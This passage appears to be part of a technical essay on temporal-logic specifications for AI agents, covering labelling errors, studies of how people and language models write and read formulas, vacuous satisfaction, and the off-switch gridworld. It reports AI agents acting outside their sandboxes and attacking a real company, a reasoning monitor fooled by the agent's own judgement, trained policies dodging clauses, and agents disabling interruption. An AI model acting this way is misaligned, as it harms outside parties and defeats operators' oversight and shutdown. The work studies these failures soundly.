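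Part of the evidence indicates that a better label would not have been enough to change what the model did. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, with added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at around 45 percent. The model abandoned its original route in every replay only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of the replays.

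A better label could still have helped an outside guard. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after a run, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Such a monitor takes its label from the agent it is supposed to check. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Many of the figures in the assessment are also labels from language models, and Anthropic says it could not check all of them by hand. It is more confident in comparisons, such as those between replays, than in absolute rates.

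In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that attacking the company was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable over the network. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the model had no definition of "authorised target" to apply.

### Words without a sharp boundary

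"Harm" is harder to define than "authorised target", which a list of hosts would have defined. Suppose the company adds the clause G ¬h, "never harm a customer". Two careful people who know all the facts may disagree about whether h is true when a customer cannot log in for ten minutes, gets the same email twice, or loses a forgotten draft. A labelling function still has to return an answer, but nobody can measure its error rate without correct answers to check against.

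The quantitative LTLf of Adalat and Belardinelli allows graded labels, so the lost draft could count as harm to degree 0.3, but someone has to choose that number. Because "always" (G) takes the minimum over time, G ¬h also has the same value, 0.7, whether a run contains one harm of degree 0.3 or ten thousand.

A company can replace the proposition "harm" with a list of events it can detect, such as "a customer record was deleted" and "the service was down for more than ten minutes". These labels can be accurate, but the list is a proxy for harm. An agent rewarded for avoiding the listed events may still cause harm that the list doesn't cover, for example by repeatedly taking the service down for nine minutes.

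### What better labels can do

The most direct remedy for the failed backup is to set b to true only after a person or a program has restored the archive on a spare machine and compared every row with the original. This stricter check takes longer, and the agent has to wait for it before deleting anything.

Redundant detectors help with random errors. If b requires two independent detectors to agree, and each reports a false backup at 0.1 percent of steps, both are wrong at one step in a million. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one false b falls from 63 percent with one detector to 0.1 percent with two. For outages, where missing one is the greater danger, either detector should be enough to make o true. The gain depends heavily on the detectors being independent. Two that read the same exit status are no better than one, and if the second repeats just one in ten of the first one's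 mistakes, the chance of a false b over 1,000 steps is still about 10 percent.

Some monitors attach a margin of error to their labels. *Conformal prediction* uses a set of test cases to find a margin that new predictions will stay within at a chosen rate. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) compares two ways to apply it. A monitor can compute the margin from its errors at single steps and carry it through the temporal operators, or it can predict the result over a whole stretch of time and compute the margin for that prediction. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the thresholds at which its propositions count as true. These margins and thresholds are reliable only if new inputs resemble the test cases, and an agent that has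 learned to exploit the detector will produce inputs that do not.

Against such an agent, labels are better if the agent can influence them only by doing the task. The hidden tests in SpecBench work this way, and so would a restore test on a machine that the agent cannot reach. But a hidden test stays independent only if nobody uses its results to train the agent or to choose between its attempts. A useful label has to depend on what the agent does, so the aim is to make a real backup the easiest way to get b.

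The remaining option is to restrict the propositions to what software can record exactly. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions such as tool calls, and software can log which calls the agent made, in what order and with what arguments. Rules about network addresses are similarly exact. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended, and a firewall can enforce that isolation without any judgment about whether a company is real.

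Labels that can be checked exactly against the log guarantee less about the world. For example, "the backup call returned success before the delete call" was true in the run that lost the customer notes. The company can also require a successful call to a restore test, and the log will record whether the agent made it, but not that the test compared only row counts, which are the same whether or not the notes are complete.

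## How reliably people and language models write and read the formulas

Accurate labels do not help if the formula is wrong. Someone has to translate what the company wants into a formula, and someone else may have to read and approve it. Several groups of researchers have measured how often people and language models write and read formulas correctly.

### Writing formulas from plain English

Greenman and colleagues ran five surveys over three years and collected more than 3,000 responses. Every question was about a very simple system, such as a panel with three coloured lights. Three surveys covered both LTL and LTLf. Their respondents were students on a British university course about LTLf synthesis and planning, in 2023 and 2024, and people connected with a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics for AI. The other two surveys covered only LTL and went to beginners on an American course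 about embedded systems. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Writing a formula | Describing a formula | Checking one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf students, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| LTLf students, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| Symposium | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium respondents had higher error rates than the students, but they had 15 minutes during a conference, and only 11 of the 24 claimed to know LTLf. The students had attended lectures on both logics and did the survey as homework, so the difference in error rates does not show that specialists know less than students.

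In every group, writing a formula was the hardest task and checking a single trace was the easiest. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) had already found that most errors in LTL arise when people translate English into formulas. They began that project after two of them attended a robot planning talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

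One common mistake came up when respondents had to write "red is on exactly once". Fourteen people answered

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This describes what happens from the last red light onwards but does not rule out earlier ones. Greenman and colleagues call this error an *implicit prefix*. Suppose the company wants the migrating agent to delete the old tables exactly once and writes F(d ∧ X G ¬d). A run with three deletions satisfies this formula, as long as none is at the last step. The orderly migration, {}, {b}, {o}, {r, m}, {d}, has exactly one deletion but violates the formula, because the strong next X requires a step after the deletion and the run ends there. A correct version is ¬d U (d ∧ N G ¬d).

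Other respondents made mistakes about the *length* of a trace. One task asked for a formula under which a blue light is on in the first state, off in the second, and keeps alternating after that. Nine responses, all from students, were

blue ∧ G(blue → N(¬blue ∧ N blue))

A trace with a single blue state satisfies this formula, although the task requires a second state. With X in place of N, the formula is correct in LTL, but no finite trace satisfies it, because each blue light requires another one two steps later. A correct LTLf formula has to insist on the second state and leave the later ones optional:

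blue ∧ X ¬blue ∧ G(blue → N ¬blue) ∧ G(¬blue → N blue)

People made the same kind of mistake when reading formulas. Seven responses described G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) as if a finite trace with a red light could satisfy it. No such trace can, because each red light requires another one two steps later, and the trace must end.

The samples were small, and all the LTLf students had the same instructor at one university. One researcher decided which answers were correct. The respondents had no software to show them what their formulas accept. Someone writing a specification for a company would have such tools and more time, but would also be describing something much more complicated than three lights. Greenman and colleagues suspect that complicated settings produce many more kinds of error.

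### Approving a formula

A person approving a specification has to judge whether *every* run that satisfies it would be acceptable, which is harder than checking one trace. For the migration formula, they have to notice that a script can back up and delete in a single step.

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two experiments on this kind of judgement, using *signal temporal logic* (STL). STL resembles LTL, but its basic statements compare a changing quantity with a threshold, such as "the distance to the flag is below 1". Its operators also have time limits. For example, F<sub>[0,30]</sub> φ means that φ is true at some point within the next 30 time units.

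*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture-the-flag on a grid. Every position came with a specification for the blue team's plans, and participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because some such plan loses" or "invalid because no plan can satisfy it".

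On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Reviewing specifications this way is dangerous because it lets faulty ones through.

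Some participants received the specifications as indented English text or a decision tree instead of a formula, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

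In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement of specifications through active learning, in which learners do something with the material instead of only reading it. In their game, an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping its distance from stationary opponents. One group only answered whether each specification was valid. The other two groups also had to support each answer by drawing routes that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning routes before calling it valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked that the routes satisfied the specification.

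The group without examples was right 62 percent of the time. The group with examples scored 66 percent, and the group with both examples and feedback scored 67 percent, although these two groups took about twice as long. The differences were not statistically significant, but after Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, each group had 15 members or fewer, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points.

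The routes people drew may explain why the exercise did not help more. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. Someone who mistakenly approves such a specification can draw three winning routes without looking for a losing one. One participant did look for losing routes, by imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. Synthesis does a similar search for the worst case, but with the environment as the opponent.

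The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Average accuracy | 45% ± 20% | 65% ± 15% |

The rise from 45 to 65 percent is therefore not evidence that people improved. Random guessing gives 50 percent with two possible answers and 33 percent with three. The second experiment also used a different game and left out people who gave up. The central question in both experiments was whether every behaviour that a specification allows would win, and both drew mainly on the same pool of volunteers. Longer specifications did not lead to significantly more errors in either experiment. The bias towards approving may be less general, since Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy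 between valid and invalid specifications.

Neither experiment used LTLf, and most participants were new to formal logic. But the games were short and the specifications were small. A reviewer who gets two in three of these right should not be the only safeguard on a formula for a production database.

### Translation by language models

The company could also describe the task in English and have a language model write the formula. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe language-model agents. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations had the intended meaning and not just valid syntax. But those translations were into PDDL, a language for describing the actions, starting state and goals of a planning problem. Writing a planning problem is a different task from writing a temporal formula, so these figures don't estimate error rates for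 LTLf.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for translating 218 requirements from real projects into LTL. The projects included a medical ventilator, an autopilot and robots for nuclear sites. Each method produced ten candidate formulas per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. This standard is generous for anyone who intends to use the first answer.

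Their own system, ARTEMIS, has the model write a sentence in a restricted form of English instead of a formula, and software can translate that sentence into LTL without ambiguity. In this language, "upon" makes a requirement apply when a condition first becomes true, and "whenever" makes it apply every time. For the migrating agent, the choice of word could determine whether it has to restore the service after only the first outage or after every outage.

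With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ARTEMIS succeeded on 1.57 times as many requirements as the best competing method, and with GPT-4.1 it succeeded on 1.43 times as many. The gap was larger for longer formulas. On 21 robotics requirements whose formulas had more than five symbols, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 38 percent with ARTEMIS and on none with any competing method. For comparison, the migration formula has 13 symbols. The test favours ARTEMIS somewhat, because every requirement in it had a plausible translation into the restricted English.

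Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so the error rates are probably out of date. But a better model does not remove the ambiguity in the requirements. For one ventilator requirement, the experts accepted 64 formulas with different meanings. A model could write any of them without making a mistake, but the formula may not express what the hospital wants.

### Showing people traces

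People are much better at judging one trace than at writing or approving a formula. Two tools from 2026 therefore generate several candidate formulas, find traces on which the candidates disagree, and ask the user which traces are acceptable.

Suppose a model offers three formulas for "no deletion before a backup": ¬d W b, ¬d U b and ¬d W (¬d ∧ b). The trace {m} has neither a backup nor a deletion. Accepting it rules out the second formula, which requires a backup. In the trace {b, d}, {m}, the agent backs up and deletes in the same step. Rejecting it rules out the first formula. If the company gives both of these answers, it has chosen the third formula, the strictest about deletion, without reading any of them. It has also noticed the problem with the script before the agent could run it.

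Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present pick, a tool that works this way. It normally shows two examples at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one or answers "unsure". Every answer counts for or against each candidate, and a candidate drops out after two votes against it. If all of them drop out, the tool reports that none fits. It works with any formal language in which software can combine and negate expressions, test them for equality and generate examples. LTLf qualifies because its formulas have equivalent finite automata.

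Prasad and colleagues first tested pick on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and on rules about who may access a resource. They recruited 50 participants online for each condition. On all seven problems, people who judged examples did better than people who chose from the list of candidates. For the access rules, 60 to 70 percent of those who judged examples found the right rule, compared with 40 to 46 percent of those who used the list. One problem, about calendar dates, had no correct candidate. About two thirds of the people who judged examples rejected every candidate, but only a quarter of those who used the list noticed that none was right.

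Fifty people who were not assumed to know LTL used pick to choose among candidate LTL formulas for three problems about coloured lights. LTL-trained respondents had written the candidates in the two earlier studies of misconceptions. The participants using pick arrived at the right formula 56 percent of the time, while the trained respondents had written a correct one 43 and 44 percent of the time in those studies.

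The comparison is unfair to the trained respondents, who had to write a formula from scratch, whereas the novices only judged traces and always had the correct formula among the candidates. The novices also did better mainly on one problem, "red is on in exactly one state", where the trained respondents had often made the implicit-prefix error. The differences on the other two problems were not significant. Even with the easier task, the novices failed 44 percent of the time. The traces were infinite, so the study did not test mistakes about where a run ends.

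ARTEMIS aims to ask as few questions as possible. It splits a requirement into parts and, for each part, tries to ask about a trace that satisfies about half of the remaining candidate formulas. Either answer eliminates about half of them, so choosing among n candidates takes roughly log<sub>2</sub> n traces. Mendoza and colleagues found that the model sometimes had to generate hundreds of candidates for a single requirement before one was plausible. For 14 percent of the requirements, it produced no plausible formula within 1,000 attempts. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces to settle on a formula, while an earlier tool, LTLTalk, needed up to 93. On average, LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS.

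These counts come from simulated users, who answered every question according to a formula that an expert had written. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so a plausible one was always available. Real users make mistakes, and in ARTEMIS a single wrong answer eliminates the right formula. Suppose that a user misjudges 8 percent of traces, as the symposium respondents did, and that the errors are independent. Over 11 traces, the probability of at least one mistake is

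1 − 0.92<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.60.

With pick, the right formula stays in the running after one mistaken judgement, but users have more traces to judge than with ARTEMIS. Participants who found the right formula with pick needed a median of 14 judgements on the problem with nine candidates, while ARTEMIS needed three in an example with nine candidates. At the same error rate of 8 percent, the probability of two or more mistakes in 14 judgements is about 31 percent, and the probability of at least one mistake in three judgements is about 22 percent. So pick's tolerance of one mistake does not necessarily make it more reliable, though this calculation does not account for users going back to change an answer.

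Both tools also depend on the list of candidate formulas. If no candidate forbids a backup and a deletion in the same step, all of them accept {b, d}, {m}, and a search for traces on which they disagree will not find it. Pick can then show examples that the last remaining formula accepts or rejects, but this trace may not be among them. Prasad and colleagues suggest generating candidates from known human misconceptions, which would cover the errors that researchers have already catalogued.

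They also suggest using pick for classical synthesis. Verification compares a system with a separate statement of what it should do, so a mistake in either may show up as a conflict between them. Synthesis derives the system from the formula, so it lacks this check. The user's judgements about traces would provide a second statement to compare with the formula.

### Explaining why a trace fails

People can also find a mistake in a formula already in use by working out what caused an unexpected verdict. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of facts about the trace that guarantees the verdict, whatever else happened. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set of facts that would have to change to reverse it.

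For the late-outage trace {b}, {o}, {r}, {m}, {o}, one abductive explanation is that step 5 has an outage and no restoration. Any five-step trace with these two facts violates the migration formula. Each of the two contrastive explanations is a single change, either removing the outage at step 5 or adding a restoration there. A company that sees these explanations can tell that the verdict depends entirely on the last step and reconsider whether the clause should apply there.

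Fionda and colleagues tested their method on 3,422 problems built from records of real business and hospital processes. It usually found a first explanation within about a second, but it listed all of them within the time limit in only about 30 percent of cases. For one set of records, the completed cases had a median of 177 abductive explanations. The experiments measured computing time and the number and size of the explanations, so they do not show whether people understand a formula better after seeing an explanation. The method also keeps the trace length fixed, so it cannot suggest the other repair for the late outage, which is to let the run continue for one more step and restore the service then.

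## Satisfying a formula without doing what it was written for

Suppose that every label is right and the formula expresses exactly what the company meant. The company runs the migrating agent 3,000 times on a copy of its system and finds no violation of F m ∧ (¬d W b) ∧ G(o → F r). But the copy never had an outage, so the outage clause, G(o → F r), was true of every run, and the company still doesn't know whether the agent would restore the service. The runs satisfied the formula *vacuously*, which means that some part of it had no effect on whether they satisfied it.

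### Finding the part that did no work

Hardware engineers met this problem in the 1990s when proving that circuit designs satisfied temporal formulas on every possible input. A design that can never send a request vacuously satisfies "every request eventually gets a grant". Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes a 1997 paper by Beer and colleagues, who reported that, in their experience, about 20 percent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment.

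The standard test makes the formula harder to satisfy and checks whether the run still satisfies it. It replaces one occurrence of a proposition with "false" if the occurrence is under an even number of negations, and with "true" otherwise. Since o → F r means ¬o ∨ F r, the test replaces either r with false or o with true. If the run also satisfies the stricter formula, that occurrence made no difference to whether the run satisfied the original. The table shows the results of three such replacements for the orderly migration and for a short run in which the agent makes a backup, finishes the migration and stops.

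| Replacement | The clause becomes | {}, {b}, {o}, {r, m}, {d} | {b}, {m} |
|---|---|---|---|
| r by false | G ¬o | false | true |
| o by true | GF r | false | false |
| b by false | G ¬d | false | true |

All three propositions affected whether the orderly migration satisfied the formula. In the short run, r made no difference because there was no outage, and b made no difference because the agent deleted nothing and so didn't need the backup it made.

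Replacing o detects a different kind of vacuity. An agent that restarts the service at every step, whether or not it is down, might produce the trace {r}, {o, r}, {r, m}. The replacement yields GF r, which is true of this trace, so the outage clause holds regardless of when o is true. The agent therefore satisfied the clause without needing to detect the outage.

For a whole system, an occurrence has no effect on whether the formula is satisfied if the stricter formula is true of *every* run, so a single orderly migration is enough to show that r can matter. Ball and Kupferman show that checking a set of test runs this way takes polynomial time.

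Sometimes a formula is vacuous whatever the agent does. In the earlier example about backups and checks, G(b → X c) ∧ G(c → X b), replacing c in the first clause with false gives an equivalent formula, because on finite traces both versions rule out all backups and checks. Running the vacuity test would have revealed this mistake before anyone built an agent. Maoz and Shalom (2020) found in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* that such vacuity is common in benchmark specifications for synthesis.

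### When vacuity matters

Engineers do not treat every vacuous pass as a problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, therefore look only for a version of the case in which a rule's condition never arises. In their experience, this version always indicates a mistake. But they were checking models, where a proof covers every possible run, and people rarely write a rule about requests for a circuit that can't receive any. A single run of the migrating agent can lack an outage without anyone having made a mistake. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025), which deals with business process logs, treats such a trace as neither satisfying nor violating the rule, because the trace contains too little information to evaluate the rule.

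Vacuity becomes a problem when someone relies on the runs as evidence. If 30 of the 3,000 test runs had an outage and the agent restored the service each time, the company can be 95 percent confident that the agent fails in less than about 10 percent of outages, since

1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095.

The overall violation rate on the copy is still below 0.1 percent. But if the real servers go down in half of all runs, the agent could violate the formula in nearly 5 percent of them without contradicting the tests.

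Ball and Kupferman distinguish *weak* vacuity, where the tests never exercised part of the specification, from *strong* vacuity, where the system cannot exercise it. More tests may fix weak vacuity but not strong vacuity. If the company's copy cannot go down, another 3,000 runs will not help, and someone has to build a copy that can.

An agent can also cause the vacuity by avoiding the condition. This may be what the company wants, since an agent that never causes an outage is better than one that causes outages and fixes them. But the agent in the earlier example that stopped before the evening's outage also avoided the condition. Both agents can produce the trace {b}, {m}, so the vacuity test flags both without distinguishing them. A policy can likewise satisfy α → φ by making the assumption α false.

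People also meet targets without doing what the targets were written for. English emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* describes hospitals making ambulances queue outside before taking their patients, which delayed the start of the four hours. A rule of the form "whenever the hospital takes a patient, it deals with them within four hours" is true of a patient still in the queue, however long the wait.

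It is safer for the testers to take the service down themselves than to add F o to the formula. With F o added, no run could satisfy the formula without an outage, so the agent would have a reason to cause one.

Language models that write verified software provide a related example. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one benchmark the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs contained a postcondition, which states what the result must satisfy. For the others, the verifier checked termination and similar properties but had no general statement about the result to prove. These programs lacked the relevant clause, rather than having an idle one. The model was also following an example in its prompt that had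 no postcondition, so the finding is mainly a criticism of reporting "verified" as a single number.

### Measuring vacuity in trained policies

In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, published in September 2026, Lorenzo Bacchiani measures vacuity in agents trained by reinforcement learning. His main example is FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. He adds two special cells, "act" and "reset", and the formula

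F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

An agent that enters the act cell must therefore visit the reset cell at the same step or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One goes through act and then reset, and the other avoids act. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether the path would still satisfy the formula if reset were impossible. Replacing reset with false gives

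F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

The path that avoids act satisfies this stricter formula, so reset did no work on it. The other path violates it.

Since a policy can produce many different runs, Bacchiani defines a *conditional vacuity score*. If φ is the formula, φ′ the stricter version and τ a run of the policy π, the score is

V(π) = Pr(τ ⊨ φ′ | τ ⊨ φ).

A proposition's score is the share of runs satisfying the formula in which the proposition's value did not affect that result. Suppose 980 of 1,000 runs of the migrating agent satisfy its formula, and 49 of those 980 include an outage. The value of r makes no difference in the other 931, so its score is 931/980, or 0.95. If no run satisfies the formula, the score is undefined.

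A high score might be unavoidable, so Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy can reach. In FrozenLake this is zero, because the path through act and reset is available. He then compares each trained policy with the others in the experiment that have nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward. The policy's *excess* is its score minus the average score of those others.

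He trained 50 policies with each of three rewards:

| Reward | Policies that avoided act | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|
| Only for satisfying the formula | 44 of 50 | +0.237 |
| Only for the task | 28 of 49 | −0.073 |
| For satisfying the formula, with shaping | 24 of 50 | −0.165 |

When policies were rewarded only for satisfying the formula, 44 of the 50 were more vacuous than their reference group. The other two counts are not in the paper, but they match the paper's averages to three decimals if every policy takes a single path and therefore scores 0 or 1. One policy trained on the task reward never satisfied the formula, so it has no score.

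Each policy is compared with the other policies, so the excesses cancel out across the experiment. The negative figure for the shaped reward, which adds intermediate rewards for progress, therefore means only that the policies trained with it were less vacuous than the rest. About half of them still avoided *act*. The task reward's figure is not clearly different from zero.

All the satisfying policies are equally good by the formula, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. A likely reason is that an agent exploring at random gets no reward after entering act unless it also happens to find reset, so it may learn to avoid act before it learns what to do there.

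The result held when Bacchiani changed the size of the rewards, the learning rate and the learning algorithm, but it comes from one clause on one small grid. In his version of Taxi, another small benchmark, every trained policy avoided meeting the condition of the audited clause, whatever the reward. In OfficeWorld, an agent may collect coffee and mail in either order, and the formula lists both orders, so every successful run leaves one order unused, which is harmless. About half of the policies chose each order, and the reward had no clear effect on the choice.

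Because the environments were small, Bacchiani could calculate scores and optimal policies exactly. For a large environment, a developer could still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs. Finding the lowest achievable score would be harder, and without it the developer can't tell whether the agent avoided the condition or never had a choice.

When two policies are otherwise equal, Bacchiani recommends preferring the less vacuous one, or retraining towards it, and adding tests that force the condition to arise. Adding tests is safer, because a preference for less vacuous policies would favour an agent that takes a service down and restores it over one that never takes it down.

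### Why dropping the clause and retraining may reveal nothing

A low vacuity score does not show that the clause influenced training, since the task reward might have produced the same behaviour. One can test for this influence by weakening or removing the clause, training again and comparing the policies, but Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be uninformative.

Suppose every run that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weaker one. If a policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1, it also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1. No policy can do better on either formula, so this policy is optimal for both, with or without the kind of shaping that Bacchiani uses.

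Without its reset clause, the FrozenLake formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Both eight-move paths are optimal for this formula and for the original. If training on the original produces the path through act and training on the weaker formula produces the other path, the learner may have broken the tie differently.

However, the theorem covers which policies are optimal, not which ones a learner tends to find. Bacchiani's two formula-based rewards also have the same optimal policies in FrozenLake, but they led to different choices often enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A consistent difference over many training runs with and without a clause could likewise be evidence that the clause affected learning, but a difference between one pair of runs could not.

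He also compared two objectives that no policy can satisfy together, one requiring a visit to act and one forbidding it. In 50 training runs per objective, the agents behaved very differently, as expected. The comparison confirms that his method can detect an effect of the formula on training but does not measure the effect of the reset clause.

Weakening can fail for simpler reasons too. Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. They contain 4,526 occurrences of subformulas that an experimenter could try to weaken. Only 631 (14 percent) passed his basic checks. For 3,482, weakening the occurrence gave the same result as weakening another one. In F goal, for instance, replacing either "goal" or the whole of "F goal" with true removes the requirement. Bacchiani trained no agents for this audit, so it shows how often the retraining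 experiment would be badly designed, not how often agents satisfied the published formulas vacuously.

### The off switch

Bacchiani also tested a safety problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which the formula clearly changed what agents did. An agent in a warehouse has to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption freezes it until the run ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, and so leaves the button alone.

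The task reward is 50 for reaching the goal, minus 1 per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the route lengths as 8 steps without the button and 12 with it. Pressing the button therefore earns 38 every time. Not pressing it earns 42 in half the runs and −100 in the other half, for an average of −29.

Bacchiani used the formula F goal ∧ G ¬button. Agents trained on the task reward alone pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents rewarded for satisfying the formula, with or without shaping, pressed it in none. These agents satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible, because an interrupted agent never reaches the goal.

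This experiment provides little evidence about whether formulas can make agents accept being switched off. The designers knew which button mattered and gave no reward to an agent that pressed it. Any optimal policy for that reward leaves the button alone, so the experiment mainly confirms that the learner found an optimal policy on a small grid. Bacchiani presents it as a conflict between two objectives, not as a solution to the off-switch problem. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training an agent on a particular gridworld's hidden safety measure would not count as progress, and using a formula that names the button comes close to that.

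The formula also leaves the agent with a reason to avoid interruption, since every interruption counts as a failure. Suppose a fuse box in the warehouse can also disable the interruption. An agent that uses it satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬button with probability 1 instead of 0.5, so training on the formula would favour using the fuse box.

One could count an interruption as success. With i for "interrupted", the formula becomes

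F(goal ∨ i) ∧ G ¬button

An agent that leaves everything alone now satisfies the formula with probability 1, so it has nothing to gain from the fuse box. But an agent that can get itself interrupted can satisfy the formula without ever going to the goal. The vacuity test would detect this, because those runs still satisfy the formula when "false" replaces "goal".

Other approaches do not name the button. Leike and colleagues found that one learning algorithm, A2C, learned to press it. Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, was indifferent to interruptions, as theory predicts when interruptions override the agent's action. This required Rainbow to learn from the action the interruption imposed, not the one it had proposed. Bacchiani's agents also used Q-learning but pressed the button, probably because his version treats being frozen as an ordinary consequence of entering the corridor. In *Discovering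 Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the agent must work out which actions are dangerous from one-bit warnings, but whoever sends the warnings must still recognise a dangerous action when it happens.

Leaving the button alone is also weak evidence that an agent accepts interruption. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored nearly perfectly on safety in this gridworld, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. When it walked onto the tile and froze, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

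*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility much more broadly. Under its definition, operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. A formula could state part of this as G ¬t, where t means "the agent tampers with any of these mechanisms", but the labelling function would have to detect every form of tampering, including tampering with the fuse box.

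The same document advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. If that puts the button out of the agent's reach, every policy satisfies G ¬button, including one that would press it if it could. The operators get the protection they wanted, but the agent's perfect record on that clause is no evidence of what it has learned.

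## What success at temporal goals shows about an agent

Reliable success at many different temporal goals shows more about what an agent has learned than a perfect record on one clause. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent accepts goals as instructions, anyone who can give it enough goals and watch what it does first can work out approximately how its environment behaves. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, even if nobody trained the agent to make predictions.

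### Goals, depth and failure rate

The simplest goals in the theorem specify a set of acceptable states and actions, and whether the agent must reach it now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals, or several sequences joined by "or". Within a sequence, each sub-goal takes effect as soon as the agent meets the previous one. For example, "eventually restart the service during an outage, then have it running at the next step" allows only one attempt. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

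The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

Pr(π ⊨ ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) max<sub>π′</sub> Pr(π′ ⊨ ψ)

If the best policy achieves a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 30 percent of the time.

The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomising. It must also be able to reach every state from every other state. The migrating agent's environment violates this condition, because the agent cannot restore old tables it has deleted without a backup. A test copy satisfies the condition only if the agent can reset the copy.

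### Reading probabilities from choices

By a "world model", Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of every transition probability. Suppose the company wants to find the probability p that a restart command restores the service, using only the agent's choices. It gives the agent a goal with two sides:

- start with action A, and then have *at most* k of 25 restarts succeed; or
- start with action B, and then have *more than* k of them succeed.

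After each success, the agent has to take the service down again before the next attempt. It cannot influence whether a restart works, so the best it can do is pick the more likely side with its first action and then make the attempts.

If k is 25, "at most k" is certain, so the agent starts with A. For small k it normally starts with B. An optimal agent switches from B to A when k reaches the median number of successes, which differs from 25p by at most one. If k\* is the first k at which the agent chooses A, then k\*/25 estimates p. The company can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state.

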